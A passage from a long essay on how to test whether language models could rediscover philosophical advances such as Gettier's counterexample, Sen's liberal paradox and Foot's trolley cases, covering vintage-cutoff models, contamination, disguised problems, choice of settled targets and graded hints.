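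Levine and colleagues ran a different kind of test on a series of vintage models whose training text ends in 1930. They showed each model a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if any of them worked. Models of the same design trained on web pages, which include a lot of code, did far better. The vintage models improved slowly as they got larger, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

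In one success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse. It might have, but a model that made small changes almost at random could also find that one within 100 attempts. The testers could check all 100 programs by running them, but somebody would have to read 100 attempts at a theory of knowledge to judge whether any succeeded.

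This is also easier than a rediscovery test because the examples in the prompt show the model what a Python program looks like. The Python results aren't evidence that a vintage model of this size could come up with Gettier's counterexample.

Levine and colleagues also present the rise in talkie's surprisal after 1930 as an early look at how well the model anticipates the future, but results from another vintage model suggest caution in interpreting such a rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese text with a cutoff of 1840 and reports its surprisal on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled later. Surprisal began to rise before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate the model's text for the period stop at 1820. It also rose in other models of old Chinese text that had no 1840 cutoff, including one whose training text contained one of the test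 histories.

The curve partly reflects how much text about each year is in the model's training data, and partly the choice of test text. This would be a serious problem for a test on Gettier. If a 1962 model predicted his paper less well than the epistemology of the 1930s, the idea might be hard to anticipate, or the model's training data might contain less philosophy from the 1950s.

### Disguised discoveries

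Stronger models have usually read the answer, so some testers try to stop them from recognising the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The model was given two competing explanations and had to identify which one reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Another pair concerned some strange crystals, which the chemist Linus Pauling explained as ordinary crystals grown together, but which turned out to be a new kind of solid, now called quasicrystals.

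The team used three historical episodes and two invented ones. They presented each episode in three versions, one with its real names, one with every name replaced, and one with the names replaced and the statistics removed. The model answered 12 times for each version, and guessing would have been right half the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
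| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| The two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The team concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it is recalling the answer rather than judging. That fits the quasicrystal results well but the made-up episodes badly. The model cannot have read the history of the made-up episodes, yet replacing the names hurt it most there and left it scoring below chance. Replacing ordinary names may make a problem harder to understand as well as harder to recognise, because the names indicate what sort of thing is under discussion. The team notes that renaming alone is known to change how well models do school arithmetic. With one model and five episodes, the experiment can't separate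 the two effects.

Renaming the symbols did not hide relativity from the model, because it could still recognise the formula. Gettier's argument would be hard to disguise for a similar reason. A tester could replace Smith and his coins with a banker and a forged note, but the argument depends on someone being right by luck. The tester would have to keep that feature, and a model trained on sixty years of epistemology would probably recognise it.

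### Problems newer than the model

Testers don't need to disguise work that came out after an ordinary model's training cutoff. Mishra and colleagues first described AInstein as a test on landmark discoveries, but their full study uses 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem, leaving out the solution. Another proposed a solution and revised it until two critics, one of them a different model, accepted it. A language model then judged whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published approach.

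The best system, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solved more than 70% of the problems according to the judge, but matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than reciting papers, and the low match rate does count against recitation. They acknowledge, though, that some of the papers may have been public before the models' cutoffs, and nobody built any of the proposed solutions to test them.

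The success rate also depended heavily on the judge. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with a different model, the success rate of a system built on Qwen-235B rose from 44% to 67%, while its match rate stayed at about 8%. Judgements of whether a proposal matches a known answer seem to be much steadier than judgements of its quality. This is encouraging for rediscovery tests in philosophy, where judging quality is the main difficulty.

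Human experts were not much more consistent. For a separate set of problems from the following year's conference, 20 researchers compared AI solutions with published ones in their own field, without knowing which was which. In 73.5% of comparisons, excluding ties, they thought the AI's solution was more likely to solve the problem. But they agreed with each other on that question only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

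The individual cases are more informative than the averages. On a problem about memory for hierarchical data, two models independently found the paper's main idea of moving a known kind of memory network into curved space. On a problem about speeding up AI agents, the published solution used a technique from computer processors, which start on a likely next step before it is clear whether that step will be needed. Both models missed this and suggested ordinary ways to make the code faster. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. The models did well with familiar methods and badly when the solution had to come from another field.

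Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, ask what makes a model more likely to discover things. They start with facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which they call monofacts. If a birdwatcher has seen most species on a list only once, the next bird is quite likely to be a new species. In the same way, the share of monofacts in a training set estimates how much remains unseen. Earlier work used this to explain why models make things up, since a model that goes beyond what it has read will often be wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a model also has to go beyond what it has read to make discoveries.

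They assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and that nearly all other unseen statements are false. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the candidates a model produces is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood on average. With a large training set, the probability of a discovery is at most about β × (monofact rate + calibration error), where calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones.

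To test this, they trained two models to propose chemical formulas, using a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. The targets were formulas that first appeared in the database between then and September 2025, and only an exact match counted. The models found more targets when more of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. This was still true when the team kept the number of different combinations fixed, but not when they trained a model on the same examples three or five times. A second experiment, on edits to DNA sequences, gave the same main result, but the team held out examples at random rather than by date.

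The dates are imprecise because a material can be known for years before it enters a database. The second stage of training also used worked reasoning from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model that could have read about the newer materials. But any leakage from that reasoning can't explain the main trend, which had already appeared after the first stage.

It is hard to say what a monofact would be in philosophy. Another result bears on whether philosophy needs its own test, which Dai and Williamson disagree about. A model trained on the DNA task was much worse at finding materials than one trained on materials, and more monofacts in the DNA data did not help. At least for this narrow sort of training, skill at discovery did not carry over from one science to another. This slightly favours Dai, since we might expect more carry-over if Williamson were right, but training a finished model on about 24,000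 more examples is very different from giving it a general scientific education.

A smaller experiment in 2026 applied a similar approach to AI safety research. The experimenter took four recent papers, kept each paper's main finding and hid the supporting experiments. Seven models then proposed up to 64 experiments per paper, and one of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, checked whether any proposals matched the hidden experiments. Between them, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. Five of those seven concerned a single technique that the paper's authors had chosen to explore. A sensible researcher could easily have chosen a different one, so the low score is weak evidence about the models' ability.

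The experimenter also asked the models whether they recognised the papers. Two said they recognised one that came out in December 2025. A reader pointed out that one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been on sale since October, before the paper came out. The experimenter agreed that the check was poor and instead gave each model a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. No model could name any author of the December paper. For a different paper, three models named four of the five authors, but the same people had written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, so the models may have guessed. The reader suggested asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper, then comparing the answer with guesses from a model that is certainly too old to have read it. The experimenter and the reader both thought that memory had not affected the results. Still, the episode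 shows that a tester would learn little by asking a model whether it has read a particular work, such as Gettier's paper.

### Can language models reach new axioms?

Some researchers think that models will keep failing these tests on the most important discoveries. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step that led to general relativity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, takes the idea of a jump from a letter in which Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those against experience.

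Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. On this account, language models are already good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. But Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by either method. He had almost no data to generalise from, because Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate and its only known failure was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury. Einstein couldn't have deduced the axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks he used abduction, by imagining physical experiences, and that AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

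The test results are compatible with this. Mishra and colleagues' models were weakest when they had to bring in an idea from another field, and the vintage models have produced nothing like a new axiom. But the results are equally compatible with a weaker claim, that small and medium-sized models rarely make such jumps. The vintage models are tiny by current standards, and no one has run these tests on a model with both a historical cutoff and the ability of the best current systems. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* lists what AI would still need for a breakthrough in physics, such as finding the right questions and staying with a risky hypothesis long enough to test it. Those seem like abilities a model could have to varying degrees.

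Zahavy's argument is least convincing where it moves from scarce data to physical imagination. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in which particle physicists introduced a new concept. In four of them, no measurement required the new concept. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for example, to cancel unwanted effects in the theory, and experimenters found it later. These physicists also went well beyond their data, but they were guided by mathematical consistency, which doesn't obviously require any experience of the physical world. According to the paper, no known automated discovery system can prove the theorems that this kind of physics needs.

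AI's results in mathematics in 2026 give more reason to doubt the argument. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models contributed that year to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and to a result on the equations of fluid flow. To find a counterexample, someone has to come up with the right object before anyone can check it. Generalising over many cases doesn't produce one, and there is no routine procedure for deducing one, so the view that AI can only generalise and deduce now looks wrong. Zahavy could reply that people supplied both the conjecture and the axioms. That reply seems fair, because solving a problem within a theory is different from replacing the theory.

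Even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, a model might still be able to do what Gettier did in philosophy. Gettier found a counterexample to a definition that other people had stated, rather than proposing new axioms, so his paper is more like the result in algebra than like general relativity. His story also requires no sense of what it is like to fall or accelerate, only some idea of how job applications work, and language models' training data includes plenty about that.

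Anyone with a computer can verify the algebraic counterexample, but Gettier's works only if readers agree that Smith doesn't know that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. A model's only test of whether they would agree is its own sense of how people use the word "know".

### LucretiusGPT

No one appears to have published a rediscovery test on a philosophical advance. LucretiusGPT resembles one in that it puts modern philosophical problems to a model built around an ancient author. According to *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, Kelly Truelove trained the model on the writings of Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus. Truelove then asked it to explain four well-known thought experiments and say what position Epicurus would have favoured on each.

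One of the four was the experience machine, which would give you any experiences you wanted while you lay unconscious in a laboratory. If pleasure is all that matters, it seems you should plug in, but many people feel they shouldn't. The model began its answer by naming Robert Nozick, the philosopher who invented the machine, and the 1974 book in which he described it. The model had clearly learned from much more than Lucretius, so nobody had withheld the advance from its training.

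Telling the model not to use modern knowledge would not have solved the problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove what a model learned from later periods. Modern knowledge may also have shaped the rest of the answer, in which Epicurus refuses the machine because its pleasures would be an illusion and he valued the truth. Nozick gave a similar reason. Epicurus held that pleasure is the highest good and that the best pleasure is tranquillity, so it isn't obvious why he would refuse the machine if it could provide tranquillity. A model that had read only ancient texts might have had him accept.

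LucretiusGPT would not count as a rediscovery test even if its training data were clean, because Nozick's advance was to think of the experience machine, and Truelove's prompt supplied it. The model only had to apply an old theory to a new case, which is a reasonable exercise in the history of philosophy but not a discovery. A rediscovery test would ask a model with an ancient cutoff whether anything besides pleasure is worth wanting, and give it credit if it came up with a case of perfect pleasure that most people would refuse.

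## Which philosophical advances are settled enough to test on?

A tester who gives a model credit for coming up with the experience machine has to assume that the idea was worth coming up with. Physicists can assume this fairly safely about general relativity because it has passed a century of experiments. Philosophers rarely have experiments to rely on, and they can mean three different things when they call an advance settled.

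People who call a philosophical advance settled may mean that someone has proved it. In 1951, for example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They may mean only that nearly all specialists accept it, as people usually say of Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Or they may mean that specialists agree it changed the debate but still dispute the answer, as with Nozick's experience machine. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the machine, but about one in eight still thought that well-being consists of pleasure or other experiences.

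A rubric for a theorem can require a correct proof, whereas one for Nozick's experience machine can reward a model for coming up with the thought experiment but shouldn't reward agreement with his conclusion.

### How much do philosophers agree on?

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. Philosophy's big questions include how the mind is related to the body and whether we have free will. His evidence includes a 2009 survey of philosophers, mostly at leading English-speaking departments, with a response rate of about 47%. Only one of its 30 questions produced more than 80% agreement, with 82% favouring the view that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is wrong. On 23 questions, the most popular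 answer got less than 60%.

Chalmers also compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. Few mathematicians reject the axioms of their subject, so they agree on what has been proved. The claims that philosophers do agree on are mostly negative, such as that knowledge is not justified true belief. When Chalmers informally asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most of the suggestions were also arguments against some specific view. They included Russell's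 refutation of one of Gottlob Frege's laws of logic and Nelson Goodman's argument that no purely formal logic of induction can work.

The philosopher Dan Kaufman goes further in a statement that Leiter published in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. Kaufman says that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and that philosophers will never gather a "pile of truths" they can all accept. He adds that theories philosophers had supposedly refuted keep coming back, such as functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Several readers objected that functionalism had never gone away.

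One reader called Kaufman's claim a selection effect. Philosophers used to ask whether matter is made of atoms and whether living things need a designer, and those questions left philosophy once people could answer them. Chalmers agrees that this explains something, but thinks too few of the big questions of 1809 or 1909 have left in this way to close the gap with science. Another reader reported listing 200 truths that philosophers largely agree on and other people often don't. A third, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results about arguments even when they can't settle the question. They know, for instance, which objections behaviourism has to answer. Lewis Ross's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* is optimistic in a different way, locating progress in small research communities rather than the whole profession.

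A rediscovery test needs only a few points of agreement, so it doesn't depend on the optimists winning this argument. People who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular argument about it fails. Kaufman's other claim, that philosophy is closer to literature than to science, is harder to answer. On his view, it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. If he is right, reproducing Gettier's argument would leave out much of what matters in philosophy, and the test would measure only the ability to find arguments and ideas.

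### Theorems

Philosophers and economists have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that some set of attractive conditions can't all hold together. Amartya Sen published one in 1970 that is short enough to give in full. Suppose a society wants a rule for deriving its ranking of a set of options from its members' rankings. Sen's conditions amount to the following.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
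- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have a pair of options that is their own business. Whichever of the two that person prefers, society prefers it too.
- **No cycles:** society never prefers *w* to *x*, *x* to *y* and so on back to *w*, since it would then have no best option.

No rule meets all four. To see why, suppose that the choice between *w* and *x* is Ann's business and the choice between *y* and *z* is Bob's. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Bob ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. The rule has to handle every possible set of rankings, including this one.

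1. Ann prefers *w* to *x*, so society does too.
2. Both prefer *x* to *y*, so society does too.
3. Bob prefers *y* to *z*, so society does too.
4. Both prefer *z* to *w*, so society does too, and this completes a cycle.

If Ann's pair and Bob's pair have one option in common, the same argument works with one fewer step. If they have the same pair, Ann and Bob only have to disagree about it.

A proof checker could confirm all this almost instantly, but no program can determine which condition to give up. Sen was willing to question the Pareto principle. Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights when insisting on them would leave them worse off. Robert Nozick objected to how Sen represented rights, arguing that rights restrict the options open to society before anyone ranks them. Philosophers still disagree about which response is right, so a fair rubric would give credit for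 the theorem but not for favoring a particular resolution.

The proof has four easy steps, so most of Sen's achievement was to think of the conditions. If a tester listed them in the prompt, only an undergraduate exercise would remain. Sen had Arrow's theorem to work from, and so would a model with a 1969 cutoff. The model could try replacing Arrow's conditions one at a time until it found another inconsistent set, but it would still have to recognize that liberalism could be written as such a condition.

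Arrow's own theorem is probably a better target because Arrow had less earlier work to build on. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in the eighteenth century that majority voting can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but proving a theorem about all possible rules required much more. Arrow's first version contained a mistake, which Julian Blau pointed out in 1957 and Arrow corrected in 1963. A tester should therefore use the corrected statement and decide beforehand how to treat a flawed proof.

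In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a positive result, that society's preferences must match a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. Every individual, and society as a whole, must follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society must be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. This is a representation theorem, which shows that preferences of a certain kind can always be written in a certain mathematical form. Harsanyi took it as support for utilitarianism. Sen and others replied that the "utilities" in the sum only describe people's preferences and may not measure how well their lives go. Here too, the proof is settled but its significance is still disputed.

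In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius published a theorem about comparing populations of different sizes. He showed that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three conclusions that most people find hard to accept. One is that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The theorem suits a test with a late cutoff, and the ChronoGPT series includes a model whose training data ends in 1999. But Derek Parfit had set out most of the problem in 1984, and Yew-Kwang Ng had published a related impossibility result in 1989, so a model trained on their work would have much less left to discover.

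### Gettier

Gettier's argument assumes that a justified belief can be false. It also assumes, roughly, that if you are justified in believing something and deduce a further claim from it, you are justified in believing that claim too. *The Inclusion Problem in Epistemology* (Blog of the APA, 2016) calls this second assumption closure.

The case assumes that Smith's false belief about his rival is justified, and that this justification carries over to the true conclusion he deduces from it. Someone who rejects either assumption, or who insists that Smith does know his conclusion, can keep the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

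More philosophers do this than the argument's reputation suggests. In the 2020 survey, about 24% of those who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Another 32% preferred a different analysis, and 31% thought that knowledge has no analysis. Some of the 24% may have had in mind a demanding kind of justification that Smith lacks, and most of the respondents weren't specialists in epistemology. Still, a substantial minority seems to reject the argument that is the standard example of agreement in philosophy. No other analysis has been widely accepted either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*.

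Gettier also had precursors. Russell's stopped clock was one, but he used it only to show that true belief isn't enough for knowledge, and did not apply it to a definition that also required justification. Indian philosophers had similar cases much earlier. The New Statesman (2024) describes one from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Buddhist writer. Someone has lit a fire to cook meat, and before it smokes, an observer mistakes a swarm of insects for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. In a discussion reported in *An Act Of Philosophical Silencing* (Chopra, 2015), a participant gives another case from Gaṅgeśa, who wrote around 1325. Someone mistakes dust on a distant mountain for smoke and infers that there is a fire there, and there is.

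These stories are very close to Gettier's, but their authors may have been answering a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* warns that translators often render the Sanskrit *jñāna* as "knowledge", although *jñāna*, unlike knowledge, can be false. For a model trained on Gaṅgeśa's work, a tester would need a specialist to help decide whether the answer was already in the training data.

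The definition that Gettier attacked was also much newer than it looks. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, found few attempts to define knowledge in nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959. Many philosophers thought that knowing was a special mental act, a direct grasp of its object, and not a kind of belief. A. D. Woozley still called this the traditional view in 1949, while arguing against it. Ayer proposed in 1947 that to know something is to have a true belief supported by good evidence, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle was calling such definitions a vogue. The idea that the definition comes from Plato also dates largely from the 1950s. Earlier scholars generally read Plato as strictly separating knowledge from belief.

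Gettier's method was fairly new as well. Verhaegh traces it partly to Norman Malcolm, who used imaginary cases to work out what knowledge requires. In a 1952 paper, Malcolm imagines friends deciding whether to walk in a gorge that may be dry. If one of them believes for no particular reason that there will be water, and there is, we say he was right but didn't know. If he believes it because it rained three days ago, we say he knew. The case would have refuted the definition if Malcolm had added that the report of rain was wrong and the water came from a burst reservoir. Gettier studied at Cornell, where Malcolm ran the graduate programme, and credited Malcolm with a "dominant influence" on his philosophical development.

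The date of the advance depends on what we count as the advance. The bare idea that a well-supported belief can be true by luck dates from the eighth century at the latest. No practical cutoff would exclude it, although a collection of mostly English text might not contain the relevant passages. The refutation of an explicit definition dates from 1963, and it could hardly have come much before 1947, because few people held the definition before then. Clay and Ontiveros write in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that, on the usual accounts, philosophy progresses only when the field does, not when one isolated thinker does. That supports 1963 as the date for English-language epistemology. But Dharmottara wasn't isolated, since later Indian philosophers also discussed beliefs that are true by accident.

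This history also affects which models are worth testing. A model with talkie's 1930 cutoff would have learned much of its epistemology from people who thought that a person who knows can't be wrong. Smith's evidence left room for error, so they would have denied that he knew anything about the coins and wouldn't have found the case puzzling. If talkie gave the same verdict, it would be repeating the standard view of its time. The verdict counts as a discovery only if the model has learned to take the definition seriously, which requires a cutoff in the late 1950s or early 1960s.

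### Distinctions, problems and theories

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke separated two ideas that philosophers had often treated as the same. A truth is a priori if we can know it without relying on experience, and necessary if it could not have been false. Kripke argued that some truths are necessary but not a priori. For example, the evening star, Hesperus, is the morning star, Phosphorus, because both are the planet Venus. Astronomers had to discover this by observation. But Kripke argued that if Hesperus and Phosphorus are one thing, that thing could not have failed to be itself.

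Chalmers lists this among the arguments that philosophers suggested as near-universally accepted. The distinction between "necessary" and "a priori" is probably safer to test on than the example, because a philosopher can accept the distinction while disputing what Kripke says about names. A rubric could therefore treat the two separately. Ruth Barcan Marcus proved a formal version of the identity claim in 1947, so the cutoff would leave part of the advance in the training data. The publication date would also be a misleading guide, because Kripke gave the lectures in 1970, two years before they appeared in print.

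When the advance is a new problem, testers can stay neutral about its solution. Philippa Foot's 1967 paper on abortion describes the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it away from five workers, but only onto a track where it will kill one person. Most people think the driver should steer. Foot contrasts this with a judge who could frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several people, which most people think would be wrong. The numbers are similar, so something else must explain why the judgments differ, and philosophers still disagree about what.

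A model could think of this without having read much, and trams were common long before 1930, so testers could try it on talkie now. They would have to require both cases, since stories about sacrificing one person to save several are very old. They would also have to search the training text for works on German criminal law, since writers in that field had discussed a similar railway case before Foot. Newcomb's problem is another candidate, with its own difficulties.

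Whole theories make the worst targets. In the 2009 survey, 26% of philosophers favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges them by their results, and 18% favoured virtue ethics. A model that reinvented one of these theories would show some ability to build a system, but most philosophers would think the theory was wrong. Theories also tend to take many people decades to develop, so it is hard to say when the advance happened or which parts a model would have to reproduce.

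### What makes a good target

Testers need an advance that they can date and that has few precursors in the model's training data. Its prerequisites have to be available before the cutoff, and it shouldn't depend on new observations. Chalmers's list of widely accepted arguments includes one from relativity against presentism, the view that only the present exists. A model with an 1890 cutoff would have to discover relativity before it could make that argument, so a failure would be weak evidence about its philosophical ability.

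It is harder to tell whether a model could reach the target by routine steps. Jimenez-Cordero describes much of philosophy as "combinatorial mapping", which means trying one kind of objection after another against a view until one works, and expects AI to become very good at it. Reaching a target this way would still show some philosophical ability, since many published papers do the same. But it would show little of the ability Dai wants to measure, which is handling unfamiliar questions.

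We can roughly check how obvious an idea was by looking at how long it took to appear after its prerequisites were in place, and how many people were working on the subject. Gettier's refutation was probably less obvious than it now seems beside Malcolm's gorge example. It came about sixteen years after Ayer's lecture, even though the subject was getting a lot of attention. Verhaegh counts 174 articles in English-language philosophy journals between 1945 and 1962 with a form of the word "know" in the title, though not all of them were about epistemology.

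| Candidate | In what sense it is settled | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's paradox, 1901 | Proved | Anyone can check it, and the older text is out of copyright | Closer to logic than to most philosophy |
| Arrow's theorem, 1951 | Proved | Few precursors | Needs economics and logic from the 1940s |
| Gettier's refutation, 1963 | Most specialists accept it | Short, and needs no technical knowledge | Has precursors, and may have been a small step by 1962 |
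| Foot's pair of cases, 1967 | Changed the debate | Testers could use existing vintage models | Hard to say which other pairs should count |
| Kripke's distinction, 1970 | Widely accepted, though his examples are less so | Affected several fields of philosophy | Partly anticipated in 1947 |

Russell's paradox does well on most of these criteria. Frege's system allowed a set for any condition, including the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Russell found this in 1901 and wrote to Frege about it the following year. Ernst Zermelo found it independently at about the same time, which suggests the work available then was enough to find it. But Frege and Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, wrote in German, so a model trained mostly on English text might lack the prerequisites.

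However, a model could solve this problem with mathematical ability alone. The targets that are easiest to score are the ones most like mathematics, where AI is already strong, whereas Dai worries about questions that nobody knows how to check. Foot's cases are closer to those questions, but testers would have less reason to trust the scores. A test would probably need both kinds of target. If a model did well on the theorems and badly on the other targets, that would be some evidence that Dai is right to treat philosophy as a separate ability.

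### Ideas that lost

Anyone choosing targets today will naturally choose ideas that became widely accepted. Some were accepted because they were right, but others may have owed their success to fashion or to who held senior posts. Chalmers gives the example of the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951, and it was unpopular for decades afterwards. Chalmers thinks this was partly because of Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of philosophers surveyed accepted the distinction and 27% rejected it. A tester in 1970 might have treated Quine's attack as a settled advance and penalised a vintage model for defending a view that most philosophers now hold.

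Testing only on advances that philosophers still accept creates a second problem. A model might reach them by reasoning well or by guessing where a debate was heading, and its score would look the same either way. Testers could try to distinguish the two by including some views that were once influential but that philosophers later gave up. If a model arrived at those just as readily, it would seem to be predicting philosophers' opinions instead of judging arguments.

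Logical positivism is an obvious choice. Its supporters held, roughly, that a statement about the world is meaningful only if experience could in some way verify it. The view dominated discussion by the late 1930s, and few philosophers defend it now. Verhaegh lists several early objections. In 1934 C. I. Lewis argued that the requirement was too strict, and Paul Weiss argued that it undermined itself, presumably because experience can't verify the requirement either. In 1939 Isaiah Berlin objected that we have to understand a statement before we can know how to verify it.

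A tester could put the positivists' questions about meaning to a model with a cutoff in the early 1920s. Proposing the verification requirement would not count against the model, since the idea attracted many able philosophers. It would be more interesting to see whether the model then raised any of these objections without being asked. Weiss's objection would be too easy as a main target, because philosophers routinely check whether a principle applies to itself, but a model that adopted the requirement and never noticed the problem would be showing poor judgement. Historians have argued that the positivists' views were subtler than their critics allowed, so the rubric should use a specific published version of the requirement.

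Testers can also be wrong about which ideas have failed. By 1963, the old view that knowledge is a mental act and can't be defined in simpler terms looked discredited. Gettier doesn't mention in his paper the possibility that knowledge isn't a kind of belief. A tester at the time could reasonably have used the old view as an example of a failed idea, and marked a model down for doubting that knowledge can be defined. In 2020, nearly a third of the philosophers who answered a question on this also doubted that knowledge can be defined.

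## How much may the model be told, and how should its answer be scored?

If the target is Gettier's refutation, asking the model whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge would give much of the answer away. Much of Gettier's achievement was noticing a problem with a definition that looked fine to philosophers in 1962. Once someone suspects the definition and looks for a belief that is true by luck, a story like the one about the coins is probably not hard to invent.

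Existing tests of scientific discovery mostly skip the step of noticing a problem. According to *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), earlier benchmarks in which models experiment in simulated worlds largely give the model the structure of the problem. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes to test problem-finding by giving a system observations, failed experiments and scraps of literature without saying where the opportunity lies. Some anomalies in this material would lead nowhere, so a system that pursued every anomaly would score badly. In philosophy, testers could give the model a dozen definitions and arguments from the period, most of which have held up, and ask which, if any, are mistaken.

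Hints are hard to remove. In *FrontierScience Bench*, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) cut the methods out of 88 AI papers so that models could try to reconstruct them. They made the cuts by hand, and one person then reviewed them all. They warn that subtle hints may remain, because researchers also describe their methods in introductions and reviews of earlier work. Philosophy papers mix the problem and the solution at least as much.

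### A ladder of hints

Testers can ask several questions, each giving more help than the last, and report how much help the model needed, rather than look for one perfectly neutral question. Designers of AI tutors do something similar. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes eight levels of help, from encouragement with no new content to a complete solution. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using five levels with a model that answers questions about images, and treats the lowest level at which the model succeeds as the least help it needs. A philosophy test could also use five levels.

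| Rung | What the tester provides | Example for Gettier's refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An open invitation to find a flaw | "Choose a view that most philosophers accept and explain what, if anything, is wrong with it." |
| 2 | The topic | "What is knowledge?" |
| 3 | The puzzle case | The story of Smith and the coins, then "What should we say about Smith's belief?" |
| 4 | The puzzle case and the standard view's verdict | The same story, with the claim that Smith knows because his belief is true and justified |
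| 5 | A choice between answers | The same story, with three options: Smith knows; he doesn't, so the definition fails; or his belief was never justified |

For Gettier, most of the advance is in the puzzle case. A model that reads the story and says that Smith doesn't know has done only what most of Gettier's readers did. For a target where the puzzle was already familiar and the advance was a solution to it, showing the model the case would give away very little. Testers therefore have to decide before the test which rungs count as rediscovery for each target. For Gettier, only the open invitation and the topic should count. The question about justified true belief falls between the topic and the case. Telling the model the standard view's verdict may even make the task harder if the model tends to agree with whatever it reads.

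Each prompt should start a new conversation, so that earlier hints don't carry over. Testers should write any follow-up questions in advance. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. People were unintentionally showing him when to stop. A philosopher who knows Gettier's paper could unintentionally guide a model in the same way, by writing "are you sure?" after a poor answer and "go on" after a promising one.

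### Bits of help

Testers can measure the size of a hint in bits. Suppose a model could pursue 1,024 equally likely directions, and only one leads to the target. A hint that singles out that direction gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a hint that rules out half of the directions gives one bit. More generally, a hint that raises the probability of success from *p* to *q* gives log₂(*q*/*p*) bits.

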